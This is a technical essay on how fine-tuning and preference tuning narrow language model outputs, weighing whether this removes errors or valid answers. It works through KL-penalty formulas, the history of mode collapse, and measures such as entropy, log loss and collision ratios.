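# Narrower outputs after fine-tuning: greater reliability or lost valid answers?

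## What becomes narrower, and the two ways to read it

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which usually makes its answers less varied. If someone requests a random number, a story or an opinion a hundred times, the earlier version gives widely varied answers, while many of the later version's answers are alike. Some researchers think the missing answers were mostly bad ones, so the narrower model is more reliable. Others think good answers have been lost too. This matters when choosing a model, because losing variety does no harm in a tax calculator but can ruin a tool for generating hypotheses.

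### A model as a spread of probabilities

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. So one can think of the model as a probability distribution over answers, meaning a list of every answer it could give to the prompt and the probability of each. Sampling means drawing an answer from this distribution. If "heads" has probability 0.7 and "tails" 0.3, a thousand samples will contain about 700 heads.

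Temperature is a setting that the user or the software chooses when the model generates text, after training. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If "heads" has a probability of 0.8 and "tails" 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the split to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 flattens it to about 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

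Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the probabilities are. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and an outcome that is certain has zero. For the integers from 0 to 100, an even spread gives 6.66 bits. If one number has half the probability and the other hundred share the rest evenly, the entropy drops to about 4.3 bits.

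One can compute entropy over the next token or over whole answers, and the two measures can differ. A model that has twenty wordings for a single opinion produces varied tokens but always expresses the same opinion. Entropy also doesn't measure whether answers are valid, meaning correct or acceptable for the prompt by a stated criterion. A separate measure, coverage, is the share of distinct valid answers that a model still produces with usable probability. Whether a probability is usable depends on how many answers one samples. For example, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten tries.

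### The stages of tuning

A base model has been pretrained on text but not fine-tuned. A tuned model has gone through one or more further training stages. These stages differ enough that it matters which of them a claim is about.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to raise the probability of those answers.

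In the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes, human labellers judged which of two outputs was better, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their judgements. An algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the tuned model's probabilities move away from those of its starting model. OpenAI's procedure used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had. If that is right, tuning largely shifts probability among answers that the base model could already give, so it makes sense to ask which answers became less likely.

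Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of judgements without a reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. "Preference tuning" covers both RLHF and DPO.

The last method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the final number in a maths solution with the known result, or runs generated code against tests, and training rewards the model when it passes. People influence the reward only by choosing the problems and checks.

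Recent models often go through several of these stages in a row. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the training data and a saved copy of the model after each stage. One line of Olmo 3 models was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Someone who finds the final model's outputs narrow cannot tell from that model alone which of the three stages is responsible.

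### Two claims about the lost probability

"Narrowing" here means any drop in the variety of a model's outputs after tuning, whether good or bad. The two readings differ on whether the outputs that lost probability were errors or valid answers, and either reading could be false for a given model on a given task.

On the reliability reading, tuning mostly removes probability from bad answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) defend a strong form of this reading in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, arguing that the apparent loss of variety comes largely from quality control and aggregation. The tuned model drops irrelevant or unhelpful content, and its longer answers combine points that the base model spreads across several answers. Their simplest example is a maths problem, where nobody wants a variety of wrong results. A similar argument applies to uncertain questions. If a claim is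 80 per cent likely to be true, an assistant that always answers "probably" is more useful than one that answers "yes" in four samples out of five and "no" in the fifth, even though the first assistant's answers have lower entropy. The reliability reading fails if the base model's answers were mostly valid already and tuning took probability from them anyway.

On the coverage reading, valid answers lost probability that they should have kept. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, supports this reading with little hedging. It describes a severe loss of creativity after preference tuning and instruction tuning, with models that refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. This reading is harder to test because it requires a reference distribution, a spread of answers against which to judge the model too narrow or too wide, and people can reasonably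 disagree about which one to use. It can also fail, because if errors vanish and the valid answers keep their old proportions among themselves, it is hard to see what has been lost.

A made-up example illustrates both readings. Suppose a prompt asks for one of the eight prime numbers below 20. A base model spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 19, so it is right 42 per cent of the time and its entropy is 4.25 bits. Tuning it one way makes it choose evenly among the eight primes. Entropy falls to 3 bits, every answer is right, and the model can still give all eight valid answers. Tuning it another way makes it always answer 7. Entropy falls to zero and every answer is still right, but the model never gives the other seven valid answers.

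Both readings are true of the model that always answers 7. Of the eighteen numbers that lost their probability, eleven were wrong answers and seven were primes, which are valid answers. A test that marks one answer per prompt would give both tuned models a perfect score, so it wouldn't show the difference between them. Real models also mix the two effects. Karouzos and colleagues separated them on tasks with checkable answers and concluded that both readings are right "in task-dependent proportions".

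### How the dispute began

Much of the argument goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022). Its author, who writes as janus and then worked at the AI safety company, compared two models that OpenAI offered to developers, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002. The term "mode collapse" already described image generators that end up producing the same few pictures, and janus used it for a drastic bias toward particular completions.

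One of the prompts was "are bugs real?". The tuned model returned very similar paragraphs each time, saying that the question has no one answer, and many of the tokens had a probability above 99 per cent. janus then altered sentences in the middle of the reply and let the model continue from there. The text usually returned to the same ending, about each individual having to decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the output became incoherent before it departed from the template.

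The random-number prompts bear more directly on the two readings. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a small bump at 42, while the tuned model's piled up on 97. Under other wordings the tuned model's top number changed, and usually held somewhere between 10 and 70 per cent of the probability. Every integer in the range is a valid answer to this prompt. There is hardly any error to remove, so quality control cannot explain the pile-up. (A user who wants one number may not mind getting 97. A user who wants a thousand will.)

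*Mysteries of mode collapse* also gives evidence that the effect depends on the prompt. When janus made the prompt look like a Python interpreter session, the tuned model's random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's. Questions and instructions, the formats closest to the tuning data, were most likely to trigger the collapse. The prompts were hand-picked and tested on a single tuned model, so they show that severe narrowing can happen but not how common it is.

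The original title wrongly attributed the collapse to RLHF. On 19 November janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus had just found a footnote in OpenAI's January announcement saying that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method. That method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives a matching account and identifies the next release, text-davinci-003, as the one OpenAI trained with RLHF.

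This did not invalidate the observations, but it left their cause unknown, and RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike of OpenAI had explained that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its narrowness from them.

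*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture and published in March 2023, added entropy measurements for text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, which commenters had identified as the true base of both tuned models. The RLHF model did not concentrate its answers on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, although text-davinci-002 did collapse on the two prompts that came from janus. The suggested explanation was the KL penalty, which keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point and which ordinary supervised fine-tuning generally lacks.

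That is reasonable evidence against the idea that RLHF is specially to blame, but weak evidence that tuning doesn't narrow models. It comes from only four prompts, each asking for one number, and two of them imitated a computer terminal, the kind of setting where janus had already seen the effect fade. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* also includes a later note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

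A comment beneath it raised the more basic question of whether next-token entropy is the right thing to measure. Its example was an anecdote that janus got from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once accidentally over-trained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, until every story it wrote ended up at a wedding party. A story can reach a wedding in many ways, so the model's next token might be about as unpredictable as any other model's, and a chart of token entropies could miss that the stories all end up in the same place.

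Later controlled studies found that tuning narrows outputs. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt, and measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. It fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully tuned lines, while variety of wording held steady or rose. In one line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning. In the other, it removed 38 per cent and DPO a further 23 per cent. These are all 7-billion-parameter models from one family, so the shares may differ in other models, but Kirk and colleagues had already found narrowing in a controlled study of RLHF. It seems safe to say that the narrowing is real and that no single stage of tuning is always the cause.

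To judge a tuned model, an evaluator can start with how much narrowing to expect from its training objective and how much variety the task calls for, then sort the lost answers into errors and valid ones. The evaluator can next test reliability, and then test coverage, first on tasks with checkable answers and then on open and contested questions. The remaining steps are to check whether users can still get the missing answers from the model and whether different training would have kept them.

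## What the training objective leads one to expect

The preference-tuning objective has an exact solution, a short formula that calculates the target probabilities from the starting model, the reward for each answer and the weight of the KL penalty. If every valid answer earns the same reward, the formula supports the view that narrower outputs are more reliable. If raters slightly prefer some valid answers, it can instead support the view that valid answers are lost, because even a slight preference can give the favored answers nearly all the probability.

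### The objective and its solution

Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) for its probability under the model in training, and r(y) for its reward. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities p that maximise

average r(y) − b × KL(p, p₀)

The average is over the answers that the model in training produces. KL(p, p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight of the penalty is b, usually written β. A larger b keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, even where moving further away would earn more reward.

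Suppose that, on the prime-number prompt, a prime earns a reward of 1 and any other number earns 0. A model that always answers 7 and a model that chooses evenly among the eight primes both average a reward of 1. But their KL divergences from the evenly spread base model are 2.94 and 0.87, so any KL penalty, however small, gives the second model a higher score.

Without the KL penalty, a model scores no higher for keeping more than one top-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if one answer has the highest reward, the model that maximises reward gives that answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

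With the penalty, the best model is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here p*(y) is the probability of y in the ideal tuned model, exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that p* maximizes the objective. The objective equals b ln Z − b × KL(p, p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, so the total rises only as p gets closer to p* and is highest when the two are equal.

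Z cancels when one compares two answers:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/b)

So the odds between two answers after tuning equal the odds before tuning times a factor that depends only on b and the difference in reward. Most of the theoretical dispute is about how large that difference is when both answers are valid.

### When only errors disappear

If two valid answers earn the same reward, the gap is zero and the factor is 1, so their odds relative to each other don't change. Wrong answers with much lower rewards become less likely. In the prime-number example, the ideal tuned model is right 66 per cent of the time at b = 1 and 99.99 per cent at b = 0.1, and the eight primes remain equally likely at both settings. All of the narrowing then comes from producing fewer wrong answers.

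Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an instance of Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/b) is the weight of the evidence for each answer, and the ideal tuned model combines the two. One of their examples is a dialogue system that must never curse. The ideal tuned model gives probability zero to any text containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every output that contains a curse would produce the same distribution without any training.

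On this view, tuning resembles filtering, which is a very clear version of the reading that narrower outputs are more reliable. Korbak and colleagues also use this view to explain why models trained with the penalty keep much of the original model's fluency and diversity.

The curse example has a yes-or-no criterion, but human preferences come in degrees, so the penalty weight b matters a great deal. Since exp(r/b) is the same as exp(r) raised to the power 1/b, setting b to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one comes close to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

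### When a mild preference removes a valid answer

To turn comparisons into rewards, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Equal rewards mean an even split among raters. A 60/40 split means that exp(r(y₁)) is 1.5 times exp(r(y₂)), a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

If the starting model gives two acceptable answers equally often and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, the formula gives tuned odds of 1.5^(1/b) in favour of the first. At b = 1 the tuned model splits 60/40, like the raters. At b = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the split is about 98/2, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the second answer and nobody judged it to be bad.

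The table compares this pair with a second pair, a good answer and a bad one, which are also equally likely at the start. In the second pair, 90 per cent of raters prefer the good answer.

| Penalty weight b | Two acceptable answers (raters split 60/40) | Good and bad answer (raters split 90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 |
| 0.5 | 69 / 31 | 98.8 / 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 88 / 12 | 99.998 / 0.002 |
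| 0.1 | 98.3 / 1.7 | bad answer about 1 in 3.5 billion |

The same exponent acts on both pairs, so a developer cannot suppress the bad answer without also suppressing the less popular acceptable one. At b = 0.5, the bad answer has nearly gone and the acceptable pair is still fairly balanced, which looks like a good compromise. But if the starting model gives the bad answer a hundred times as often as the good one, b = 0.5 still leaves the bad answer slightly ahead, and the developer has to lower b further.

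Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result. If a share s of raters prefers one answer to another, the ideal tuned model gives the first answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times s^(1/b). The result covers both RLHF and DPO, which have the same ideal solution. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a b between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent 1/b between 10 and 100. At b = 0.1, if two answers start out equally likely, an 80/20 split among raters gives them probabilities of 99.9999 and 0.0001 per cent.

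They blame the KL penalty, which may seem odd when Korbak and colleagues credit the same penalty with preserving variety. The two accounts are compatible. Subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the tuned model's entropy and the average log-probability that the starting model gives to its answers. So a single number b weights two different aims, spreading answers out and sticking to text that the starting model finds likely. Raising b makes the tuned model more varied, but it also pulls the model back toward the starting model's errors. (Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights for the two aims.)

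One of their illustrations seems too strong. They argue that even if people hardly care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the ideal RLHF model would pick one nearly every time. The formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/b, so the result depends on b. If raters split 52/48, the favoured word appears 99.97 per cent of the time at b = 0.01, but only 69 per cent at b = 0.1. If they split exactly evenly, the formula doesn't change the words' relative odds at any b.

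Why raters disagree also matters. A 60/40 split could mean that people have different and stable tastes, in which case suppressing the minority's answer loses something that many users want. Or it could mean that one answer is better and raters often misjudge it, in which case sharpening the split removes mistakes, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues allow for this second possibility. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference data they used, and they cite work attributing much of that disagreement to random noise. They offer this noise as one reason their own method lost quality when they pushed it toward reproducing the raters' split. The formula gives the same result for both kinds of disagreement because it contains only the size of the split.

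Disagreement on this scale is common. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between raters of 68 and 72 per cent in two RLHF projects. If every pair of answers split raters in the same proportion, an agreement rate of about 70 per cent would mean a split of roughly 82/18, which is enough to nearly eliminate the less popular answer at b = 0.1.

### Equal rewards and rare answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the ideal output distribution is often concentrated even in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which seems to avoid this problem by giving every correct answer a reward of 1 and everything else 0.

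GX-Chen and colleagues argue against the common belief that narrowing comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks associate one direction, KL(p, p₀), with settling on one peak of a distribution and the other, KL(p₀, p), with covering all of them. They show that this intuition doesn't carry over to a penalty added to a reward. The penalty, the rewards, the starting model and b together determine the distribution that training aims for. Under common settings, that distribution can put most of its probability on one region of high reward, whichever direction the penalty uses. When it does, an algorithm that solves the problem perfectly will produce a narrow model.

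One of the two reasons given is the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At b = 0.001, given as an example of a low penalty weight, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The other reason applies when two answers have equal rewards. The factor in the odds formula is then exp(0), which is 1 for any b. Lowering the penalty weight removes more errors, but it cannot make a rare valid answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

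Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods, and the starting model uses the first in 30 per cent of its attempts and the second in 0.3 per cent, getting the rest wrong. The ideal tuned model uses the first method 99 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. The two methods are still far from equally likely, but the rare one is now about three times as likely as before. The chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred attempts rises from 26 per cent to 63 per cent.

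"Designed to mode collapse" is therefore a fair description of the exponential problem but a rather strong one for the case of equal rewards. In that case, the ideal tuned model keeps every valid answer the starting model had, along with the starting model's uneven distribution over those answers. That unevenness is a fault only when the tuned model is compared with an even spread over valid answers. Compared with the starting model, tuning with equal rewards only removes errors.

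The balance at low b is fragile, however. In the maths example an extra reward of 4.6 × b would put the rare method level with the common one, and at b = 0.001 that is less than half a hundredth of a point. Any small bonus that happens to favour one method, say for shorter solutions, could decide which of them the model uses. (GX-Chen and colleagues turn this sensitivity to use by adjusting the rewards deliberately.)

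*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026) argues that the choice of divergence for the penalty has been neglected in this kind of training. It reports maths and database-query experiments in which a different divergence improved results over both single and repeated attempts. This is some evidence that the penalty's form matters in practice, but it doesn't refute the claim that simply reversing the KL divergence leaves a concentrated target.

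*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the ideal tuned model does too, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential never gives zero. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can still be too small to matter. With raters split 60/40 and b = 0.01, the less popular answer comes up about once in 400 quadrillion samples, so in practice users will never see it, even though its probability is not zero.

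### Raters who prefer typical text

The case for pure error removal needs raters who reward valid answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

r(y) = true usefulness + α × ln p₀(y)

where α measures how strongly raters favour text that the base model finds likely. (Their equation also has a noise term.) If α is positive, an ordinary answer earns more than an unusual one of the same quality.

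To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Helpfulness ratings rose with the likelihood of the text under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 (both ±0.07).

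With the biased reward in the optimum formula, the tuned probability of equally useful answers is proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/b. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. If the exponent is 3, an answer that was twice as likely as another before tuning becomes eight times as likely. Unlike in the 60/40 example, the loss is systematic, because the valid answers that lose probability are the ones that were already rare.

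Inserting 0.57 into the exponent would not reliably forecast how narrow a model will become. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which is much smaller for a long text. Matching pairs of answers on correctness also leaves other differences in quality. A correct answer can be muddled or incomplete, and raters may prefer the more typical text partly because it is clearer. The estimates are therefore good evidence that raters favour likely text, but weaker evidence that this preference is always a bias. None of this applies when a program checks the final result, because the check doesn't depend on how familiar the solution looks.

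### What happens on the way to the optimum

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how outputs change during training and attribute the narrowing to the average-reward objective itself. They use an idealised model with one adjustable score per answer, which training changes in small steps to raise the average reward. Each step changes an answer's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the score of the more probable one rises faster.

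Suppose two valid answers have probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, and the remaining 60 per cent are errors. Valid answers earn 1 and errors earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and each valid answer has an advantage of 0.6. Multiplying this by each answer's probability gives the common answer a push of 0.18 and the rare one a push of 0.06. The ratio between their probabilities begins to grow from 3 to 1, and so does the common answer's push. Solving the equations for this case shows that the ratio reaches about 24 to 1 by the time errors are down to 1 per cent. The rare answer's probability has then fallen from 10 per cent to 4, even though the answer was correct every time.

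For equal rewards, the optimum formula gives the opposite result: the ratio would still be 3 to 1, and the rare answer would have risen to about 25 per cent. The results differ because the idealised equations leave out the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully, so their account applies most directly to training with a weak penalty or none.

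The claim that collapse is inevitable also needs some qualification. As errors disappear, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages shrink toward zero and the drift slows. It would stop if no errors remained. In the example, cutting errors from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the ratio from 24 to about 74, so the rare answer keeps becoming less likely, but ever more slowly. A real training run stops at some point. A real network also doesn't have a separate score for each answer, so training it toward one correct solution may make similar ones more likely too.

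### What the theory leaves open for a given model

An evaluator of a finished model usually doesn't know the quantities in the formula. In preference tuning, the first of these, p₀, often comes from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Equal rewards would then preserve that model's proportions, not the base model's, so they wouldn't restore variety that supervised fine-tuning had removed, as it did in the Olmo 3 models.

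Supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the target data, and that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to the target. Whether a model is more or less varied than the target depends on the model and the dataset.

The effective exponent is hard to know as well. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b, so a published b means little without the scale of the rewards. Some developers have also varied b during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers in the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the KL divergence, then raised b when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had moved too little.

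Training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that the Bayesian description holds as training converges, and that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. A lightly trained model can therefore keep valid answers that the formula would nearly eliminate. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target for tuning and failing to reach a good one, and either could produce a narrow model. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

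Finally, the formula removes answers with low reward, some of which may be good. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates some kind of wrong answer, a low b will concentrate probability on it, making the language model narrower without improving its reliability or coverage.

Even so, the odds formula offers a test that doesn't require knowing b or the rewards. If tuning has only removed errors, the odds between any two valid answers should be the same before and after tuning. An evaluator who can sample from both models can measure those odds.

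## Deciding how much variety is right, and measuring it

To measure the odds between two valid answers, an evaluator has to be able to tell when two outputs count as different answers, which depends on the task. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can treat two proofs of it as the same answer, but someone who teaches the theorem would count them as different. An evaluator therefore has to decide what should vary, and how much, before choosing a measure.

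### What should vary

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight categories by what a user would consider a meaningful difference between two answers. It calls this kind of difference functional diversity.

| Category | Example prompt | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing except wording |
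| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, not the result |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | The solution or the method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
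| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Theme, tone, structure and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view taken |

A model that always answers "Mexico" to the first two prompts is right every time. That is what a user wants on the first prompt, but on the second the model leaves out about twenty other valid answers.

Sorting prompts this way takes judgement. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 200 prompts and disagreed on 11. GPT-4o matched the agreed labels 82 per cent of the time, but the much smaller Mistral 7B matched them only 46 per cent of the time, so an evaluator shouldn't leave the sorting to a weak model.

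The sorting matters because one model can vary too much on some tasks and too little on others, and an average over all prompts can hide both problems. Jain and colleagues drew five answers per prompt from GPT-4o at temperature 1 and counted how many were functionally different. The average was 2.11 on questions with one correct answer, 1.40 on creative writing and 1.19 on requests for advice. Most of the factual questions came from a set chosen to be hard, so much of the variety there was probably guessing.

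### What to compare the model with

The categories describe which differences count, but most don't specify how much variety a model should show. A fair die has an exact target of one sixth per face. For a riddle, the evaluator needs a reference distribution because there is no exact target.

The base model is the obvious baseline for measuring what tuning changed, but it is a poor standard for what the model should do, because its variety includes errors, irrelevant text and any imbalance from the pretraining data. Human answers suit a model meant to represent people, such as a simulated survey respondent, but they also contain mistakes and vary with who is asked. A stated target, such as "each of the eight primes equally often", is the clearest of the three standards, but it works only when someone can list the valid answers.

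A loss of variety relative to the training data can look good or bad. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compare model outputs with the training data available for a task. They report that models wrote only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception, and that models produced efficient code more often. Both outputs are less varied than the data, but the reviews misrepresent what readers thought, while few people would object to having fewer slow programs.

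*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives a more formal comparison with human text. It calls a model entropy calibrated if the model's entropy equals its log loss on human text. Both are averages of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Entropy is the average over answers the model writes, and log loss is the average over answers people write. Log loss is high when people often write things to which the model assigns low probability, so it roughly measures coverage.

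Suppose 70 per cent of people answer "yes" to a question and 30 per cent answer "no". Four models would score as follows.

| Model's yes/no split | Entropy (bits) | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 0.29 | 1.35 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model is too narrow, with entropy far below its log loss. The third is slightly too varied, with entropy above its log loss. The last row shows a weakness of the test, since a model that splits evenly is calibrated by this definition even though it is more varied than people are. An evaluator should look at log loss as well as the gap between log loss and entropy, because log loss is lowest when the model's split matches the human one.

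Cao and colleagues gave models from four families the start of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution, and had them continue it for up to 1,024 tokens. The base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. Human text showed no such rise. The researchers suggest that a model occasionally picks a rare token, which becomes part of the text it continues from, and the errors build up. Larger models were hardly better calibrated on prose. The measured scaling exponent for text was about −0.1, and at that rate, cutting the calibration error tenfold would require ten billion times as much data.

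If a base model's long outputs are more varied than human writing, some of the narrowing that follows is a correction, which supports the reliability reading. But instruction tuning both lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the entropy of the largest tuned models ended up too low. Higher log loss means that human continuations became less likely, as the coverage reading predicts. A chat model has its own style, though, and may give human wording a low probability while still making the same points, so the higher loss doesn't prove that ideas were lost.

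Lowering the temperature had the same two effects as tuning. But Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it would be, which calibrates the model without raising log loss. Nobody can use the procedure as it stands, because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

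### Models that vary too much

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses a simpler measure, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. This collision probability is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, so it is 0.5 for a fair coin. Its reciprocal is the effective number of answers, which is 2 for the coin. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

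The first comparison with people used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. In each prompt, the researchers described a respondent by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked the model for the letter of one answer option. They recorded the model's probability for each letter and compared these probabilities with how often two real respondents from the same group agreed. The General Social Survey alone gave 18,270 combinations of question and group, each with at least 60 respondents.

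They tested four small instruction-tuned models. Three were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level at 0.99 to 1.10. After supervised fine-tuning on all the available survey answers, every median was between 0.99 and 1.02. On the General Social Survey, however, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B on small amounts of data first made it much narrower, raising its ratio from 0.99 to 2.22, before more data brought it back near the human level.

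A model can have a ratio of 1 even when its answers do not match people's. If 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B, a model with those numbers reversed has a ratio of exactly 1. Something like this seems to have happened in the surveys. Before fine-tuning, the median distance between a model's answers and the human ones was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey. Even for the model whose ratio looked right, at least about a third of the probability would have to move to make the answers agree.

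The clearest cases of too much variety came from programming problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared their structure with that of people's Python programs that a judging system had accepted. A score below 1 meant that the model's programs were more varied than people's. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models scored 0.74 and 0.84, and the two Gemma models scored 1.04 and 1.64. Fine-tuning on accepted programs moved all four scores closer to 1.

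These code results are weaker than the survey results. The comparison included every model program that Python could parse, even if it didn't solve the problem, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong programs. Before fine-tuning, only 43 and 14 per cent of the two Qwen models' outputs parsed. The larger Qwen model also ran in a reasoning mode by default while the smaller one did not, so the models weren't sampled in the same way. Still, together with the excess entropy of base models and GPT-4o's shifting answers to factual questions, these results are enough evidence to conclude that a language model can be too varied as well as too narrow.

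### What each measure computes

The measure most people try first is token entropy, which averages the entropy of the next token over the positions in an answer. (Two to the power of this average is the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step.) This average can hide the loss of an opinion when nearly all the entropy comes from wording. For example, a 100-token answer with half a bit of entropy per token has 50 bits in total, and an even choice between two opposite opinions contributes only 1 of them. If tuning removed one of the opinions and left the wording alone, the average would fall from 0.50 to 0.49 bits per token, a change too small to notice.

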